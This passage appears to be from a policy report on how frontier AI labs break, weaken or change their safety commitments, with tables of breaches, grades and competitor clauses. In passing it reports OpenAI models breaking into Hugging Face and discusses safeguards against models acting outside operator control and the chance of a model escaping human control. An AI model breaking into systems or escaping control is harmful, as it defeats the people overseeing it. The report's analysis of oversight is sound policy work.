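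| Google, March 2025 | To publish safety information about major new models | Journalists and campaigners | About two weeks | Criticism, including from 60 British lawmakers | OpenAI released a model without a safety report in April |
| xAI, May 2025 | To finish its safety policy by 10 May | The Midas Project, a campaign group | A few days | Criticism | No known response |
| xAI, July 2025 | To be open about how it handles severe risks | Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic | About a week | Criticism | Some of their staff complained publicly |
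| OpenAI, February 2026 (disputed) | To follow its own safety framework, as California law requires | The Midas Project | A few days | Criticism and a possible fine | No known response |
| Anthropic, disclosed August 2026 | To screen for chemical and biological misuse | Anthropic | Eleven months | A worse rating in its own risk report | No known response |
| Anthropic, August 2026 (a gap, not a clear breach) | To report how much AI is speeding up its research | METR | Twelve weeks | Criticism | No known response |

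There are few known cases, and they exclude any breach that nobody noticed. Most of the promises were also unilateral, so rivals had given up nothing in return and had less reason to punish a company for breaking its promise than they would under a safety agreement. The cases are therefore better evidence of how people discover broken promises than of how labs would treat a rival that broke an agreement.

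### Documents that were visibly missing

In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies agreed to publish policies for handling severe risks by February 2025, and four more joined later. Only twelve companies had published a policy by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Mistral and Zhipu, which both signed in Seoul, still had none in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

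Ten months after the deadline, eight of the twenty signatories were in breach. The other twelve knew this but did not withdraw their own policies in protest. This is limited evidence that companies will keep a commitment when rivals break it, because publishing a policy takes little effort and some of the companies in breach, such as Samsung and IBM, were not close competitors of the leading labs.

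xAI published a draft in time for the February deadline and said it would finish the policy by 10 May 2025. The Midas Project pointed out within days that the date had passed, and xAI published the final version on 20 August. In July it had also released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on safety tests. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised this publicly, and xAI published a report about six weeks after the release.

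Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short safety report about three weeks later, saying the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Both companies could say they had kept their promises because they decided which releases the promises covered.

These breaches were easy to detect because anyone could see that a document was missing. They also stood out because other labs had published theirs.

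Rivals' employees led the criticism only in the case of Grok 4. As with corporate fraud, most of the problems were exposed by people who didn't work for rivals. The researchers who criticized Grok 4 had nothing secret to reveal, so the case provides little evidence about whether a lab would report what it had learned about a competitor's hidden training run.

Companies may have done worse at keeping promises that outsiders can't check. The wiki page *Lab Behavior & Industry* gives compliance scores for sixteen companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House from 2023 onwards. The average score was 53 percent, with a range of 17 to 83 percent. On protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model), the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero. However, a company with good security can still score badly if it disclosed little.

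The second group of companies to sign averaged about 45 percent, below the overall average. Later members of an agreement may be less committed than its founders, in which case adding labs also lowers the average level of commitment. But the second group included companies with quite different businesses, so the promises may have suited them less well.

### An accusation under California law

METR quotes California's frontier AI law as requiring large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. Companies can still choose much of what their frameworks contain.

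In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of ignoring its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capabilities as "High", and the group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting outside its operators' control. OpenAI denied a breach, saying those safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, but it acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

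The accusation came within a week of the release because OpenAI had published both the rating and the framework. Outsiders could compare the two without an informant, though they could not settle what the framework meant.

The law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which OpenAI earns in less than an hour. If the fine were the only penalty, even certain detection would deter only breaches worth less than $1 million. A company found in violation might lose much more in customers or political support, but it can reduce that risk by writing a vaguer framework. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that new laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold companies to account, which makes their wording more important than it was when the frameworks were purely voluntary.

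### Problems that outsiders could not see

Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests, had a gap for eleven months. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic raised its assessment of chemical and biological risk but still rated it as low.

The lapse seems to have been accidental, so the threat of punishment would not have prevented it. It is still useful evidence about how long detection takes. Outsiders noticed missing documents within days or weeks, but the weakness in a safeguard lasted most of a year, even though the company was not trying to hide it. A company that was trying to hide such a weakness could presumably do so for longer.

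METR found a more ambiguous problem in November 2026. In its August report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version METR read was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

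Small differences around two mattered because of Anthropic's own policy. Under the version in force since July, Anthropic reaches a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" when two conditions hold, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises them:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
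- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI doing the research, not to more computing power or other inputs.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning.

In a separate assessment of October 2026, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. On an index combining many benchmarks, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted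 for roughly 80 percent of the increase by October.

These findings show a gap between Anthropic's public and private statements, but not a clear breach. The public figure matched the company's central estimate, but Anthropic left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. Crossing a threshold does not by itself break a promise. Anthropic would have broken one if it had known in July that it had crossed the threshold and then avoided the resulting duties, but METR found only that an earlier crossing was plausible.

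Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had written in a securities filing that it might "imminently" do so. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. Because the rule covers expectations as well as observations, Anthropic had considerable freedom to decide when the rule applied.

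In May, METR (2026) had also concluded that Anthropic's previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Anthropic then changed the threshold itself, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists the update. The change may have been an improvement, but repeated changes make it harder for an evaluator to show that a company has broken a rule.

METR published its review twelve weeks after the August report. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its former pace, it made as much progress in that time as it previously would have in about five and a half months. METR also depended on documents and interviews that Anthropic chose to provide. A lab that expects evaluators to publish its private doubts might write fewer of them down.

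### Changing the promise instead of breaking it

A lab that no longer wants to keep a promise can openly change it. This is not defection as defined here, because the lab is not pretending to comply. Better detection doesn't deter such changes, because they are already public.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, examined such changes in its July 2026 index. It collected public documents up to 3 June and sent nine companies a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. The scores below run from 0 to 4.3.

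| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D− | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

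The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. The institute reports that some of these companies cited what their competitors were doing. In December 2025, METR had found conditions for halting development in the policies of eight companies, including these four, although some of the weakening came before that.

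The grades reflect reviewers' judgments of safety practices, not a count of broken promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the panel included prominent researchers and advocates who share the institute's concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models, which customers can adapt with their own controls. Reviewers also have less reason to give a good grade to a company that publishes little or ignores the survey.

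Even so, the top three labs' scores average 2.32 and the other six average 0.75, so expanding an agreement from three labs to nine would add companies with much weaker records. An agreement that can survive among the top three might fail among all nine, even if group size had no effect of its own.

Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026. It had previously promised to stop training a model if it could not guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Under the new policy, it promised to delay development only if its leaders believed both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

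*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would easily discard their safety policies once they became inconvenient. Hermle and Leicht argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not pay for huge training runs at a company whose safety commitments reduced its returns. If they are right, replacing a lab's leaders would not solve the problem, because their successors would need the same money.

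The same four companies also relaxed bans on military uses of their models. OpenAI changed its policy in January 2024, Meta and Anthropic opened their models to American defence work later that year, and Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. All four companies had the same incentive, a government with a large budget. As with the countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty, the order of these changes does not prove that one caused the next.

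Keeping some of its limits seems to have hurt Anthropic more than any lapse in the table hurt the company responsible. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance and, the institute notes, forfeited the contract. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal court found one such designation unlawful in August 2026, but an appeals court upheld a parallel one in September. A lab that expects the government to punish it for keeping a promise has one more reason to drop the promise.

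### What labs say they will do if a rival proceeds without safeguards

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined thirteen published safety frameworks and found that at least six took competitors' models into account. Several companies reserve the right to weaken their safeguards if a rival releases a similarly capable model with weaker ones. They reason that strict safeguards achieve little if a dangerous user can use the rival's model instead.

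| Company and version | What matters about rivals | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | One develops or releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards | Lower its own safeguards in that area | Confirm the facts rigorously, announce the change, avoid a meaningful rise in overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | One passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate |
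| Anthropic, February 2026 | Whether Anthropic is ahead of them | Continue developing if it is not | Match or exceed competitors' safety efforts |
| Google, September 2025 | Public models with similar capabilities have weaker security | Lower its own level of security | None specified |

As of September 2026, The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* still warned about a clause that lets one lab lower its standards if a rival releases first. In 2025, Google removed a line that made its adoption of some protections depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it still describes certain measures as effective only if the whole industry applies them.

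Such clauses can set a lab's tolerance threshold as low as one breach by a rival. Detecting one lab's breach then allows every other lab to relax its own commitments. The lab that broke its commitment loses some of its advantage when the others follow, but everyone becomes less safe.

More labs make it more likely that one of them will trigger the clauses that let the others relax their safeguards. If each rival has a 10 percent chance in a given year of releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, a lab with two rivals has a 19 percent chance of being free to relax its own. With five rivals the chance is 41 percent, and with eleven it is 69 percent. The rival doesn't have to belong to the agreement, so a release by DeepSeek could let American labs relax their safeguards even if they had all kept their promises to one another.

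OpenAI's conditions would limit the damage if OpenAI followed them. Suppose six labs have safeguards at level 10 and one drops to level 4. A lab that must stay more protective than the defector can go no lower than 5. But it has to judge the defector's safeguards correctly, which Williams and colleagues argue is difficult because companies keep some protections secret and lack good methods for evaluating even their own.

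Mistakes could start a cascade even if no lab defects. Suppose lab B underestimates lab A's safeguards by two levels, so it thinks A is at 8 when A is at 10. B moves to 9, believing it is still one level safer than A. C makes the same mistake about B and moves to 8, and each later lab repeats the pattern. The least careful lab ends up at level 8 in a group of three and level 5 in a group of six. In a group of twelve, the eleventh lab would reach zero.

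Williams and colleagues also question the claim that a second unsafe model adds little risk. An attacker may not know about the first model, may find it hard to use, or may benefit from combining the two. Accidents tend to increase with the number of people using unsafe models. If one model has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, adding a second could double that chance.

Anthropic's February clause has a different weakness. If six labs adopted it, at most one would have a duty to delay, because only one lab can be ahead at a time. If the race were so close that no lab thought it was ahead, none would have to delay. The duty could pass to a new leader after the first one slowed down, but a lab has an incentive to see itself as second.

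The promise to match competitors' safety efforts works in the opposite direction, because a lab that has made it must catch up if another lab adopts a stronger precaution. In autumn 2026, rival labs had a chance to show how readily they would do so.

### What spread in September 2026

At 10 a.m. Washington time on 12 September, Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace of AI development. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of three rival labs endorsed it within nine hours: Elon Musk at 11 a.m., Sam Altman at 12:30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis at 7 p.m.

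They may have been responding to the same events more than to one another. Coxon had resigned four days earlier, members of Congress were demanding action, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face that summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a shared standards body before Amodei's essay appeared, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. Altman announced that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, partly because of its safety work, in an interview he gave the day before the essay.

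The clearest case of one lab following another is OpenAI's decision to admit outside evaluators. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them whatever its rivals did. ABC News reported that Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic announced its METR team on 15 October, and OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November, nine weeks after the essay. OpenAI gave its assessors narrower access than Altman had promised. It may have followed through partly because of the government, since the White House Accord, signed on 29 September, had already committed all six companies to outside audits.

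Other proposals addressed companies' conduct less directly. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Musk suggested American and leading Chinese labs test one another's models before release, and that OpenAI backed a bill in Congress that would require embedded evaluators. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that evaluators cannot change companies' behaviour without supporting measures, such as a duty to fix the problems evaluators find. In the deterrence condition, evaluators can raise the probability of detection (p), but someone else has to impose the loss that follows (L).

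Amodei has described how good practices spread in a "race to the top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. More rival employers could strengthen this effect by giving researchers who care about safety more alternatives. But this is one executive's account of his own company's influence, and the effect is limited to practices that candidates can see.

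Calls for a slower pace have not visibly led to one. METR's October assessment found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as a year or two earlier, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) contrasted this speed with the calls for a slowdown. Anthropic had not broken a promise, because Amodei had committed it only to letting evaluators in and had made limits on speed depend on coordination among companies and governments. David Sacks, a former Trump official, publicly dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government.

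OpenAI briefly paused its own training. Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced the pause, Axios reported in July. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026), a less well-established source, reports that OpenAI also paused its largest reinforcement-learning run in August after researchers rated GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities "Critical" under the company's own framework. METR's figures show no sign that Anthropic slowed down in response.

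Earlier calls for a pause had the same condition. The Future of Life Institute notes that they would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on verifiable terms, and no company had committed to going first. Each additional lab that must agree makes that condition harder to meet. A lab can admit evaluators without the same coordination, because doing so alone loses it little ground to its rivals. That is probably why OpenAI followed Anthropic on evaluators while neither lab committed to slowing down alone.
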